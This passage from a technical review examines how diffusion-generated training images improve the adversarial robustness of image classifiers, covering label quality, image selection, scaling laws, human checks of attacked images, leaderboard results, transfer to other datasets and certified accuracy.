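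At 20 steps, class-conditional EDM images gave 63.35% robust accuracy and 91.12% clean accuracy, compared with 62.45% and 89.76% for unconditional images. The class-conditional images also had a slightly lower FID, so their advantage could come from better image quality or from better labels.

The table above helps to separate the two. Class-conditional images made in ten steps had an FID of 2.48, clearly worse than the 1.96 of the best unconditional images, but they produced a more robust classifier (62.81% against 62.45%). Image quality as measured by FID therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the obvious alternative is the labels. A classifier labelled the unconditional images. It was wrong on nearly 4% of test photographs and is probably wrong at least as often on generated images.

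This also helps explain the gain of about two points from replacing DDPM with EDM. With a million DDPM images, Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 to 61.51% robust accuracy. Switching to unconditional EDM adds about 0.9 points, and conditioning on class adds another 0.9. The comparison is rough, partly because Wang's team kept only the best-scoring fifth of its images.

In the Princeton comparison, conditioning the generator on a class seems to have had the opposite effect. With ordinary training, all three generators whose images were labelled by a classifier gave higher clean accuracy than all four whose labels were the classes they were conditioned on. The three included WGAN-ALP and E2GAN, which both had poor FIDs. Princeton's classifier was very accurate, whereas a GAN conditioned on "deer" may sometimes produce an image closer to a horse. The Princeton ranking therefore depends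 on both the images and their labels, and the BigGAN variants may have done poorly partly because of their labels.

DeepMind's BigGAN results support the same conclusion. DeepMind generated five million BigGAN images and kept the million that an ordinary classifier scored highest, which should remove many mislabeled images. A WRN-28-10 trained only on these reached 43.34%, about ten points more than Princeton's ResNet-18 reached with BigGAN variants that had much lower FID. The larger network and different training procedure explain perhaps half of this gap, since the equivalent gap for DDPM was 5.3 points.

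Labels can't explain everything, however, because ARC doesn't depend on them and also ranked the three BigGAN variants last. Those variants' images therefore seem to be further from photographs. It is likely that a class-conditional generator is better if it reliably produces images of the requested class, as EDM appears to, and that otherwise an accurate classifier gives better labels.

### Choosing individual images

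Even a good generator produces some bad images, so it might help to keep only the best. Sehwag and colleagues used one of their discriminators to select them. For each DDPM image, they considered every version within 0.25/255 of the original and took the lowest probability the discriminator assigned to any of them being generated. They called this the image's "synthetic score". A low score means that a tiny change is enough to make the discriminator classify the image as a photograph.

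They sorted six million images by this score into ten equal groups and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the photographs. Robust accuracy differed by up to four points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring groups, which is a large effect for images from the same generator.

Very little of it remained in the final models. Compared with a random choice, the selection added 0.3 points for the WRN-34-10 and only 0.1 for the ResNet-18. Under the ℓ2 limit, the gains were 0.7 and 0.4 points. One reason is that the team kept 10 million of its 15 million images, so the selection could remove only the worst third. A stricter selection would have left fewer images or required generating far more. The smallest of these gains are well within the variation that other groups found between runs.

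Choosing images by how confidently an ordinary classifier labels them is simpler, but it can reduce diversity. DeepMind's filtering improved the FID of the VDVAE images from 36.88 to 26.44, presumably by removing failed images, but worsened the FID of the BigGAN images from 11.07 to 13.78. Images that a classifier labels confidently tend to be typical of their class, and the BigGAN images already had too little variety.

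In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in ordinary image classification. They divided the photographs of each class into two groups. A photograph is homogeneous if it is the nearest neighbour of at least one other photograph in its class, and heterogeneous otherwise. The groups are about equal in size. Generated images resembled the homogeneous group more closely, which suggests that generators overproduce typical pictures.

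The method gives a generated image a higher score if it is similar to a real photograph and if it differs from that photograph in the direction away from the typical pictures of the class. With these two criteria weighted equally, classifiers trained only on selected EDM images reached 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 300,000 images, compared with about 500,000 when images were selected at random.

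The best balance between similarity and diversity depended on the generator. Selecting almost entirely for similarity worked best for StyleGAN2, the weakest of the three that Liu and colleagues tested. Giving more weight to diversity worked better for EDM and its successor EDM2. The best weight for diversity also rose with the number of selected images, since a large set already contains plenty of typical pictures.

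Selecting generated images for the wrong quality can give lower accuracy than choosing them at random. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, another type of image network, on the photographs plus three million generated images. Accuracy was 73.54% with randomly chosen images and 74.02% with images selected by their method. It was 70.88% with the images that best matched their class names according to CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text.

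These results measure accuracy on clean images, corrupted images and images from other sources, so they don't show that the same selection would help against an adversary. But they suggest why Princeton's score helped so little. The score measures only resemblance to real images, and the team applied it to ten million images from a good generator, the setting in which Liu and colleagues found that resemblance matters least.

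A different approach is to steer the generator during sampling instead of discarding images afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues proposed this for adversarial training in 2023, with a method called contrastive guidance.

For now, the simplest policy may be to use all the generated images. Wang and colleagues reached 64.05% robust accuracy with five million EDM images and no selection, compared with 63.35% with the best-scoring million, over the same number of training epochs.

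## How far do more images, bigger networks and longer training take it?

On CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 gains little from more than a few million images unless it also trains for longer. Longer training eventually stops helping too, unless the network is larger. Researchers have raised robust accuracy to between 73% and 75% by combining more images, longer training and larger networks, but each further point takes more computation than the last.

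### More images

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on sets containing different numbers of EDM images. The last column is an estimate of how many different generated images were used in training at least once, assuming 14 million random draws over the whole run, with repeats allowed.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy | Different images seen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | – |
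| 100,000 | 58.85% | 0.1 million |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 0.5 million |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 1 million |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 4.7 million |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 7.5 million |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 10.1 million |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 12.2 million |

The first 500,000 images account for 8.4 points of the improvement, and the next 49.5 million add only 1.8. Clean accuracy levels off at about 91% with a million images.

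The last column suggests that training was too short to make use of all the images. Going from 5 million to 50 million images makes the set ten times as large, but in 400 epochs the network trains on only 2.6 times as many different images. Wang and colleagues concluded that the network was too small, but short training is a simpler explanation.

### Longer training

The same network went well past 64.5% robust accuracy when it trained for longer. With 20 million images, it reached 63.69% after 400 epochs, 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400. Network size therefore can't explain why the first curve levelled off where it did.

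The two experiments' results differ slightly at 400 epochs (64.27% and 63.69%) because the second used batches of 2,048 images instead of 512 and a smaller share of original photographs. Larger batches mean fewer updates to the network in the same number of epochs, which may explain the lower figure. In a separate test with five million images, however, the result rose from 63.90% with batches of 128 to 65.50% with batches of 2,048. That test gave 65.21% with batches of 512, over a percentage point more than the table above shows for five million images, so its other settings probably differed.

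Longer training helps only if there are enough images. Without generated images, it lowers robust accuracy. With a million generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs and doubling the batch size raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, from 63.35% to 63.96%. With 20 million, going from 400 to 800 epochs raised it by 2.0 points.

After 1,600 epochs, the WRN-28-10 scored about the same with 50 million images (67.17%) as with 20 million (67.14%), and another 800 epochs added less than 0.2 points.

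### Bigger networks and better images

A larger network could still improve. With 50 million EDM images and 2,000 epochs, the WRN-70-16 reached 70.69%, 3.4 points above the best WRN-28-10. With only a million images and 400 epochs, its lead had been 2.2 points. The smaller network evidently lacked the capacity to benefit fully from the EDM images, which limited it to about 67%. Later groups have tried a different optimizer, a different loss and an extra training signal on the WRN-28-10, and the best of them reached 67.86%.

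In 2021, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind went from one million to 100 million images from a weaker generator, DDPM. Robust accuracy rose from 60.73% to 63.38% for the WRN-28-10 and from 64.20% (which includes the benefit of CutMix) to 66.10% for the WRN-70-16. For a ResNet-18, it rose from 56.66% to 58.50%, according to the entries on RobustBench. Training also increased from 800 epochs to 2,000, so these gains come from more images and longer training together.

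Increasing network size alone improved DeepMind's results only slightly once the networks were large. With a million generated images, a WRN-106-16 reached 64.58% robust accuracy, only 0.4 points more than the WRN-70-16.

Generator quality can matter as much as a very large increase in the number of images. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with a million EDM images for 400 epochs, and it was about as robust (63.35%) as the one DeepMind trained with 100 million DDPM images for 2,000 epochs (63.38%). The training procedures also differed somewhat, so the better generator may not be the only reason Wang's team needed fewer images and epochs.

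### Putting the limits into one formula

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data and computation. Researchers fit these formulas to many training runs and use them to plan larger ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) presents the first scaling laws for adversarial training that include the quality of the generated images.

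The team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California trained eight wide residual networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. It used seven sources of generated images, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Five were EDM with different numbers of sampling steps. The other two were PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models, and discriminator guidance, in which a second network corrects a diffusion model during sampling. The networks trained on between 5 million and 100 million generated images and no original photographs. With rare exceptions, each run used each image only once. The study took more than 230 training runs.

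The main formula is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where B′ = B·(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E·(1 + FID)^ε. Here N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. L is the TRADES loss on test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third term, E′, stays however large the network and the training set become. The exponents ε and ζ set how strongly image quality affects the second and third terms.

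Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted the other five constants to 40 runs with the best images. They then held those constants fixed and found ε and ζ from three sets of EDM images. The formula accurately predicted the loss of networks trained on two sets it had not been fitted to. It did badly when they included the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54. They therefore also fitted a more complicated formula, in which the benefit of further images runs out sooner if the images are poor. In a third method, they ignored image quality and fitted a power law to the lowest loss that any network had reached at each level of computation.

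Comparing networks fairly also requires knowing how much compute their training takes. The team found that it takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, within 1% for every run, whereas the usual estimate for a language model is 6·N·D.

Part of the difference comes from the attack. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as running the network three times. An adversarial step takes about as much as 27 runs: 20 for the ten PGD steps, one for the network's output on the unmodified image, which the attack needs, and six for the TRADES loss and the update. Adversarial training therefore takes nine times as much computation. The remaining factor of about 145 arises because image networks apply each weight at many positions in the picture.

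For high-quality images, the formula's best use of more computation is to increase the network size and the number of images at almost the same rate. With ten times as much computation, the network should be three times as large and the number of images a little over three times as large. For the poorest images, the power-law method allocated much more of any added computation to the network, since additional bad images help less.

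### The record of 2024

The WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for the computation used to train it, according to all three methods. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a WRN-82-8, which has less than a third of the parameters, with about the same total computation. It was trained on more than three times as many images and was 0.9 points more robust. In the table, robustness rises with training computation. I calculated the computation in the first three rows from the formula above, and the image counts include repeats.

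| Network | Parameters | Images seen in training | Operations | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, Wang and colleagues | 36 million | 20 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 63.69% |
| WRN-28-10, Wang and colleagues | 36 million | 120 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 100 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8, Bartoldson and colleagues | 79 million | about 340 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 71.59% |
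| WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | over 316 million | 500 million | over 10²¹ | 73.71% |

The last network set the record, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It trained on about 300 million unique images generated with EDM, PFGM++ and discriminator guidance. One training image in eight was an original photograph.

The first two increases in computation, each sixfold, added about 3.5 points apiece. The last increase was about fivefold or slightly more and added only 2.1. By early 2024, better planning could still save some computation (the team matched the earlier record with 20% less), but most of the progress came from using more.

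Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network on generated images alone, showing it each image once. The network reached 71.7%, a point above the previous record, which was set by training on both generated images and photographs.

For a given amount of computation, one network size reaches the lowest loss. A network half that size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss, so anyone who will use the classifier heavily may do better to train a smaller network for longer than the formula recommends.

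### Would scaling ever solve the problem?

According to the scaling laws, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. That is a billion times as much computation as the record network took, so Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress needs better training methods and network designs.

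The estimate of the compute required is more convincing than the estimate of the plateau. The largest runs behind the laws took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so 10³⁰ is an extrapolation by a factor of four billion. The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. Two of the three methods include a minimum loss that scaling cannot reduce, estimated at 0.56 and 0.55 for PFGM++ images. The power-law method has no such term, and for the same images it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, below both minimums. The training runs are too small to show which method is right.

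Better generators would help in either case, but not by much. With perfect images, the permanent loss would fall from 0.56 to 0.48 under one formula and from 0.55 to 0.52 under the other.

### When the attack changes what the picture shows

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for an independent reason why accuracy might stop short of 100%. An attack on a 32-by-32-pixel photograph may sometimes change what the image shows, even within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which is meant to prevent this. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer, a classifier that labels it "deer" has not made a mistake in any useful sense.

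The team examined the 2,629 attacked test images that its best network misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, each assigned every image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then did the same for the unmodified photographs.

On the attacked images, the people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. The people's accuracy was about 25% lower than on the original photographs, and each person's fell by at least 21%. If we assume they would have recognised all 7,371 attacked images the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, which is close to the plateau the scaling laws predict.

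The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. Most of the others showed nothing recognisable. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

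I think the study shows convincingly that some attacked images no longer match their labels, because several people independently saw the same wrong object in many of them. The exact numbers are much less certain. There were only three people, all from the research team, and they misclassified at least a tenth of the unmodified photographs, so some of the "invalid" images may just be bad photographs. The team also removed only images that the network had got wrong. If it had checked the other 7,371, it might have found invalid images that the network happened to label correctly, and removing those would have lowered the network's score.

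The agreement between the two figures of 90% may also be a coincidence, because the human figure depends on which network the attack targeted. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found in 2023 that perturbations fool people more easily when the targeted network is robust, so people might do worse on attacks against a better network. Human accuracy also isn't a strict limit for a classifier, which could use details in the image that people can't see. The two figures give good reason to doubt that 100% is a sensible target, but they don't establish the right one.

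### The leaderboard since 2024

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the WRN-94-16 from 2024 first for CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and the WRN-82-8 from the same study third. Second was a copy of the leading network modified after training with MeanSparse, a method that filters small variations out of a network's internal signals. The modified copy scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack.

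Every network in the top ten trained on generated images or contains a network that did. The best entry without generated images came eleventh, at 66.56%, and used half a million photographs from Tiny Images. The best network trained with neither generated images nor outside photographs had 58.09%. Since the leading methods all use generated images, the differences near the top come mostly from other things. The fourth-placed network, for example, is a redesigned wide residual network trained on 50 million generated images, and it scored 0.4 points higher than the standard WRN-70-16.

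In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher result outside the leaderboard, with 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Vision transformers cut an image into small patches and learn which patches to compare. Unlike wide residual networks, they have no built-in emphasis on neighbouring pixels. Researchers had considered them unsuitable for small datasets because they overfit.

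Generated images removed much of that disadvantage. Wu and colleagues found that a mid-sized vision transformer, ViT-B/2, reached 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on photographs alone, and 73.8% when trained with 90% generated images. The best share of generated images was slightly higher than the 80% that Wang and colleagues had used for wide residual networks, which fits the idea that transformers need more data.

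The team reused the 50 million EDM images that Wang's group had already published, so the improvement came mostly from the architecture and longer training. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 reached 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for a WRN-70-16 with three times as many parameters. The larger ViT-L/2 reached 72.17% in the same number of epochs, and training it for 10,000 epochs added 2.8 points. At the speed the team reports, that longer run would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

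The transformers also used a newer optimizer, Lion. A WRN-28-10 trained with Lion reached 67.42%, only 0.1 points more than before, so the optimizer alone doesn't explain the transformers' advantage. But the transformers did depend on Lion, because ViT-B/2 trained poorly with the older optimizer.

ViT-L/2 and the record WRN-94-16 were each trained on about 500 million images, counting repeats. About 300 million of the WRN-94-16's images were distinct. ViT-L/2 was trained on only 50 million distinct generated images, each used about eight times, yet it scored 1.3 points higher. Several things differ between the two training runs, but the comparison suggests that the number of distinct images no longer limits the best networks. RobustBench did not list ViT-L/2 in April 2026, so its result comes from the team's own evaluation.

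### Learning from the generator directly

Generated images are one way to pass on what a diffusion model has learned. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues at National Taiwan University proposed an extra training signal that comes from the diffusion model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while removing noise from an image.

The method adds a little noise to an unattacked training image, passes it through a frozen copy of EDM and records the representation from the middle of the network. Meanwhile, the classifier processes the attacked version of the same image and forms its own representation. A small additional network, P, converts the classifier's representation into the same format as EDM's. The total loss is

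L_total = L_adv − λ · cos( P(h(x + δ)), r(x) )

where L_adv is the usual adversarial loss, h(x + δ) is the classifier's representation of the attacked image, r(x) is EDM's representation of the unattacked one, and cos is the cosine similarity. The team set the weight λ to 1.2. The classifier therefore learns to represent an attacked image much as EDM represents the original. On CIFAR-10, this adds about 4% to the training time, and the finished classifier needs neither EDM nor P.

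| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Without the extra signal | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 200 | 55.27% | 57.71% | 2.4 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% | 64.09% | 0.7 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% | 67.86% | 0.6 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 66.41% | 67.68% | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31% | 72.03% | 0.7 |

Clean accuracy also rose in every row, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. The gains in robust accuracy are small with many generated images, but they are larger than the variation between three repeated runs, which was at most 0.2 points. With a million images, the extra signal helped a WRN-28-10 about as much as doubling the training time or using five million images. On ImageNet, with 4 million generated images and a limit of 4/255, it raised the robust accuracy of two pretrained networks by 2.1 and 0.7 points.

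The largest gain came without any generated images, which suggests that the classifier learns some of the same things from the images and the representations. But the two had opposite effects on how many independent directions in its own representation the classifier needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Generated images reduced the number from 14 to 11. The extra signal from the representations raised it from 14 to 42 without generated images and from 11 to 15 with them, so the classifier spread its information across more directions.

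Huang and colleagues also tested whether any network trained on noisy images would do as well. They trained the same part of EDM's network to classify noisy photographs instead of removing the noise, and used its representations as the target. With a million generated images, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached with no extra signal. Representations from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, gave 63.60%, a smaller improvement than EDM's. These results are good evidence that learning to generate images, not just exposure to noise, makes the representations useful.

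## Do the gains hold on other datasets and other kinds of robustness?

Researchers at Princeton and DeepMind found that generated images raised robust accuracy on every dataset they tried. The gains ranged from about five percentage points down to a third of a point on ImageNet, the largest and most varied dataset. The benefit is also less consistent for kinds of robustness the network was not trained for.

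### From CIFAR-100 to ImageNet

The table gives results on six datasets besides CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the classifier sorts into four classes by sex and whether the person is smiling. AFHQ contains photographs of the faces of cats, dogs and wild animals. TinyImageNet contains images from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The ℓ∞ limit is 8/255 except on ImageNet, where it is 2/255 for the small images and 4/255 for the large ones.

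| Dataset | Original training images | Study | Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | Sehwag and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 27.8% | 31.2% | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 1 million, DDPM | 30.03% | 33.49% | 3.5 |
| SVHN | 73,000 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 56.83% | 60.90% | 4.1 |
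| CelebA | 120,000 | Sehwag and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 1 million, DDPM | 60.2% | 63.4% | 3.2 |
| AFHQ | 15,000 | Sehwag and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 300,000, StyleGAN | 84.3% | 86.5% | 2.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 100,000 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 21.56% | 26.66% | 5.1 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 1.2 million | Sehwag and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 400,000, DDPM | 28.1% | 28.4% | 0.3 |
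| ImageNet, 256-pixel generator | 1.2 million | Gowal and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 5 million, DDPM | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.9 |

As on CIFAR-10, some of these gains shrink against a better baseline. On CelebA, Sehwag and colleagues reported a gain of 3.2 points over plain adversarial training, but the gain fell to 1.5 points when they used TRADES both with and without generated images. On CIFAR-100, the best earlier method they list reached 29.3% robust accuracy, and a version of their network with the same clean accuracy reached 30.5%.

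The AFHQ gain looks small partly because the baseline was already high. Generated images removed 14% of the errors under attack, the same proportion as for Princeton's ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which gained seven points. At the easier limit of 4/255, where the AFHQ baseline was 93.3%, they added only 0.2 points. On ImageNet there was plenty of room to improve, but generated images removed only 0.4% and 1.5% of the errors in the two studies.

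Better generated images helped more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with a million EDM images and reached 38.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. DeepMind's best network of the same design, trained with a million DDPM images, had reached 34.64%. The improvement was 4.1 points, compared with 1.3 on CIFAR-10. Labels may be part of the reason, since EDM images need no pseudo-labels and a classifier that assigns pseudo-labels makes more mistakes with a hundred classes than with ten. With 50 million images and longer training, the EDM result rose to 42.67%, almost six points above the best RobustBench entry that used outside photographs.

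SVHN benefited less from the change of generator. With a million images and the same training length, EDM images gave 61.85% and DDPM images gave 61.09%. Training twice as long on 50 million EDM images raised the EDM result to 64.01%.

### A generator that has seen more photographs

The largest gain in the table, on TinyImageNet, has a different source from the others. Gowal and colleagues generated the additional training images with a DDPM trained on all of ImageNet, so the classifier indirectly learned from over a million photographs outside its own training set.

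Wang and colleagues ran the experiment both ways. All four networks below are WRN-28-10s tested at 8/255.

| Generator | Generator's training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| EDM | TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| DDPM | ImageNet | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| EDM | ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The two EDM runs used the same number of images, batch size and number of epochs. They differed in the share of original photographs (40% and 20%), but that is unlikely to explain the 7.9-point gap. Less than a fifth of the total 9.7-point improvement was achieved without outside data. The older DDPM with ImageNet data also did better than the newer EDM without it, although the DDPM had the advantage of longer training.

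Some of the benefit may come from overlap between the datasets. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the larger generator may have trained on pictures from the TinyImageNet test set. If so, its images would give the classifier an unfair advantage.

Even without any overlap, the ImageNet results show only that a generator is a convenient way to pass on information from a large collection of photographs. This is useful to someone with a small dataset and access to a generator trained on a related, larger one. It doesn't show that the small dataset contained unused information, which is the surprising part of the CIFAR-10 finding.

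The 1.8-point gain from the generator trained only on TinyImageNet is the fairer comparison, and it is much smaller than the nine points the same team gained on CIFAR-10 with the same number of images. TinyImageNet has 500 photographs per class, as CIFAR-100 does, but it has more classes and its images have four times as many pixels, so a generator probably learns less well from it.

### Why did ImageNet gain so little?

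One explanation is that ImageNet already has enough photographs. It has 24 times as many as CIFAR-10, but they are spread over 1,000 classes, so each class has about 1,200 photographs, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

Gowal and colleagues provide some evidence about this by training for two lengths of time. Without generated images, their ResNet-152 on ImageNet reached 40.04% robust accuracy after 100 epochs and 44.44% after 200. On CIFAR-10, longer training on photographs alone lowers robust accuracy because the network overfits. The ImageNet network was still improving, so there was little overfitting for the generated images to prevent.

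Generated images helped more in the shorter run, adding 2.27 points at 100 epochs and 0.86 at 200. They seem to have made the network learn faster, and some of that advantage disappeared when the baseline trained for longer. The opposite happens on CIFAR-10, where longer training makes generated images more useful.

Gowal and colleagues favour limited capacity as the explanation: a network with little capacity has none to spare for imperfect images. When they repeated the 200-epoch comparison with a smaller network, ResNet-50, the gain was only 0.18 points, which is consistent with this theory. But two networks are not much evidence, and 0.18 points is too small to distinguish from zero.

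A more basic problem with the Princeton experiment was that it had only 400,000 generated images, a third as many as the original photographs, whereas on CIFAR-10 the team had 200 generated images for every original. Sehwag and colleagues had also chosen their real-data share, 40%, using CIFAR-10. With that share, each generated ImageNet image counts four and a half times as much as each photograph, which is hard to justify when the photographs are better and more plentiful. DeepMind gave the photographs a share of 80%.

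The number is small because the pictures take so long to generate. On the same four graphics cards, 100,000 ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels took 26.1 hours, about eleven times as long per picture as for CIFAR-10. Matching the CIFAR-10 ratio of 200 to one would have taken seven years. To save computation, the team also used a less demanding form of adversarial training and a ResNet-18, which is a very small network for a thousand classes.

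### ImageNet with a newer generator

Results from 2026 suggest that the early ImageNet gains were small because of the generators and networks of the time. Huang and colleagues generated 4 million images of 256 by 256 pixels with LightningDiT, a diffusion model from 2025. They used a limit of 4/255 to train ConvNeXt-B, which is convolutional like the wide residual networks, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

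| Network | Without generated images | With 4 million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 49.40% | 54.34% | 4.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.62% | 54.88% | 3.3 |

These gains are several times as large as DeepMind's and far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was at most 0.44 points. The gains include the effect of any difference in training length between the runs with and without generated images. Clean accuracy rose too, by 2.5 and 0.9 points.

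The original photographs were the same 1.2 million as before, so generated images can help substantially even when the dataset is large. The number of generated images can't explain the improvement, because DeepMind had used 5 million. The networks weren't much larger either. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 each have just under 90 million parameters, compared with about 60 million for ResNet-152.

The remaining differences are that LightningDiT is a much better generator than the DDPM of 2021, and that Huang and colleagues started from networks pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images with a method called DINOv3. A pretrained network may make better use of generated images because it doesn't have to learn basic visual features from them. One might also expect pretraining to reduce the need for extra data, yet the generated images still added several points. No experiment has yet separated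 the effect of the generator from that of the pretraining.

### Attacks that the network did not train against

All these networks were tested with the same kind of attack they were trained against. The method also works when the training and test attacks both use the ℓ2 norm. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 128/255, Wang and colleagues reached 84.86% robust accuracy, compared with 80.42% for the best earlier network trained with DDPM images. Training against one norm and attacking with the other is a harder test.

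Huang and colleagues did this with networks trained on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ attacks, using an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which is almost exactly 128/255.

| Network trained against ℓ∞ attacks | Generated images | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 69.78% |

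The networks trained with generated images are more robust to ℓ2 attacks, which they weren't trained against, but the improvement is smaller than for ℓ∞ attacks. With a million generated images, accuracy is 8.1 points higher under ℓ∞ attacks and 4.4 points higher under ℓ2 attacks than with none. The networks and training procedures also differ, so the images may not account for the whole gain. The WRN-70-16 is the most robust of the four to ℓ∞ attacks, but it is slightly less robust to ℓ2 attacks than a much smaller network. All four are far less robust to ℓ2 attacks than a WRN-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained against those attacks with 50 million images, which reached 83.63%.

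On ImageNet, the effect depended on the network. Against ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 2.0, generated images raised the ConvNeXt-B's accuracy from 40.01% to 43.54%, but lowered the ViT-B/16's from 53.26% to 50.75%. The ViT's accuracy varied by about a point between runs, so the drop is probably real.

The drop disappeared when the team added its extra training signal from a diffusion model's internal representations. With that signal, the transformer reached 55.41% without generated images and 55.81% with them. A model trained on generated images can therefore resist other attacks well, but a high score on the attack used in training doesn't guarantee that it will.

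### Certified accuracy

An attack can miss a perturbation that fools the classifier, so researchers have also tested whether generated images increase certified accuracy. The Princeton team used randomized smoothing, which gives any classifier a provable robustness guarantee. It classifies many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most common answer.

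The guarantee, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019, depends on how often the copies agree. If the classifier gives the winning class with probability p, where p is more than ½, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal's cumulative distribution function. The reason is that a perturbation only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the winning class must keep more than half of the probability, whatever the classifier does elsewhere.

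Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Sehwag and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 noisy copies of each test image. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability, not certainty. At their settings of σ = 0.25 and a radius of 110/255 (about 0.43), the classifier must be right on about 96% of an image's noisy copies for the image to count as certified.

Training for this purpose does not require attacking the network. The loss rewards the right answer on the clean image and penalises any difference between the network's outputs on that image and a noisy copy. As before, the team trained on a mix of original and generated images.

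| Training data | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (Carmon and colleagues) | WRN-28-10 | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-10 and 500,000 photographs (Carmon and colleagues) | WRN-28-10 | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 and 10 million DDPM images | ResNet-18 | 79.4% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 and 10 million DDPM images | WRN-28-10 | 80.4% | 66.2% |

Generated images raised certified robustness by 7.6 points, about as much as Princeton's main gain under AutoAttack. The gain was larger than from half a million extra photographs, though there were 20 times as many generated images. Certification doesn't rely on finding an attack, so these gains can't come from AutoAttack failing to find harmful perturbations.

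However, the guarantee covers much smaller changes than the usual test allows. A perturbation that changes each of an image's 3,072 numbers by 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 111/255, so the certificates cover ℓ∞ attacks up to roughly 2/255, a quarter of the standard limit. Reaching 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, the classifier would have to be right on all but about two in a trillion noisy copies, which no practical number of samples could establish. A larger σ would lower the required accuracy but make the images harder to recognise.

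*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) observed that diffusion images are easier to classify than the original photographs, according to Huang and colleagues. If generators produce too few difficult images, adding more of their images would eventually stop helping with the difficult photographs in the test set.

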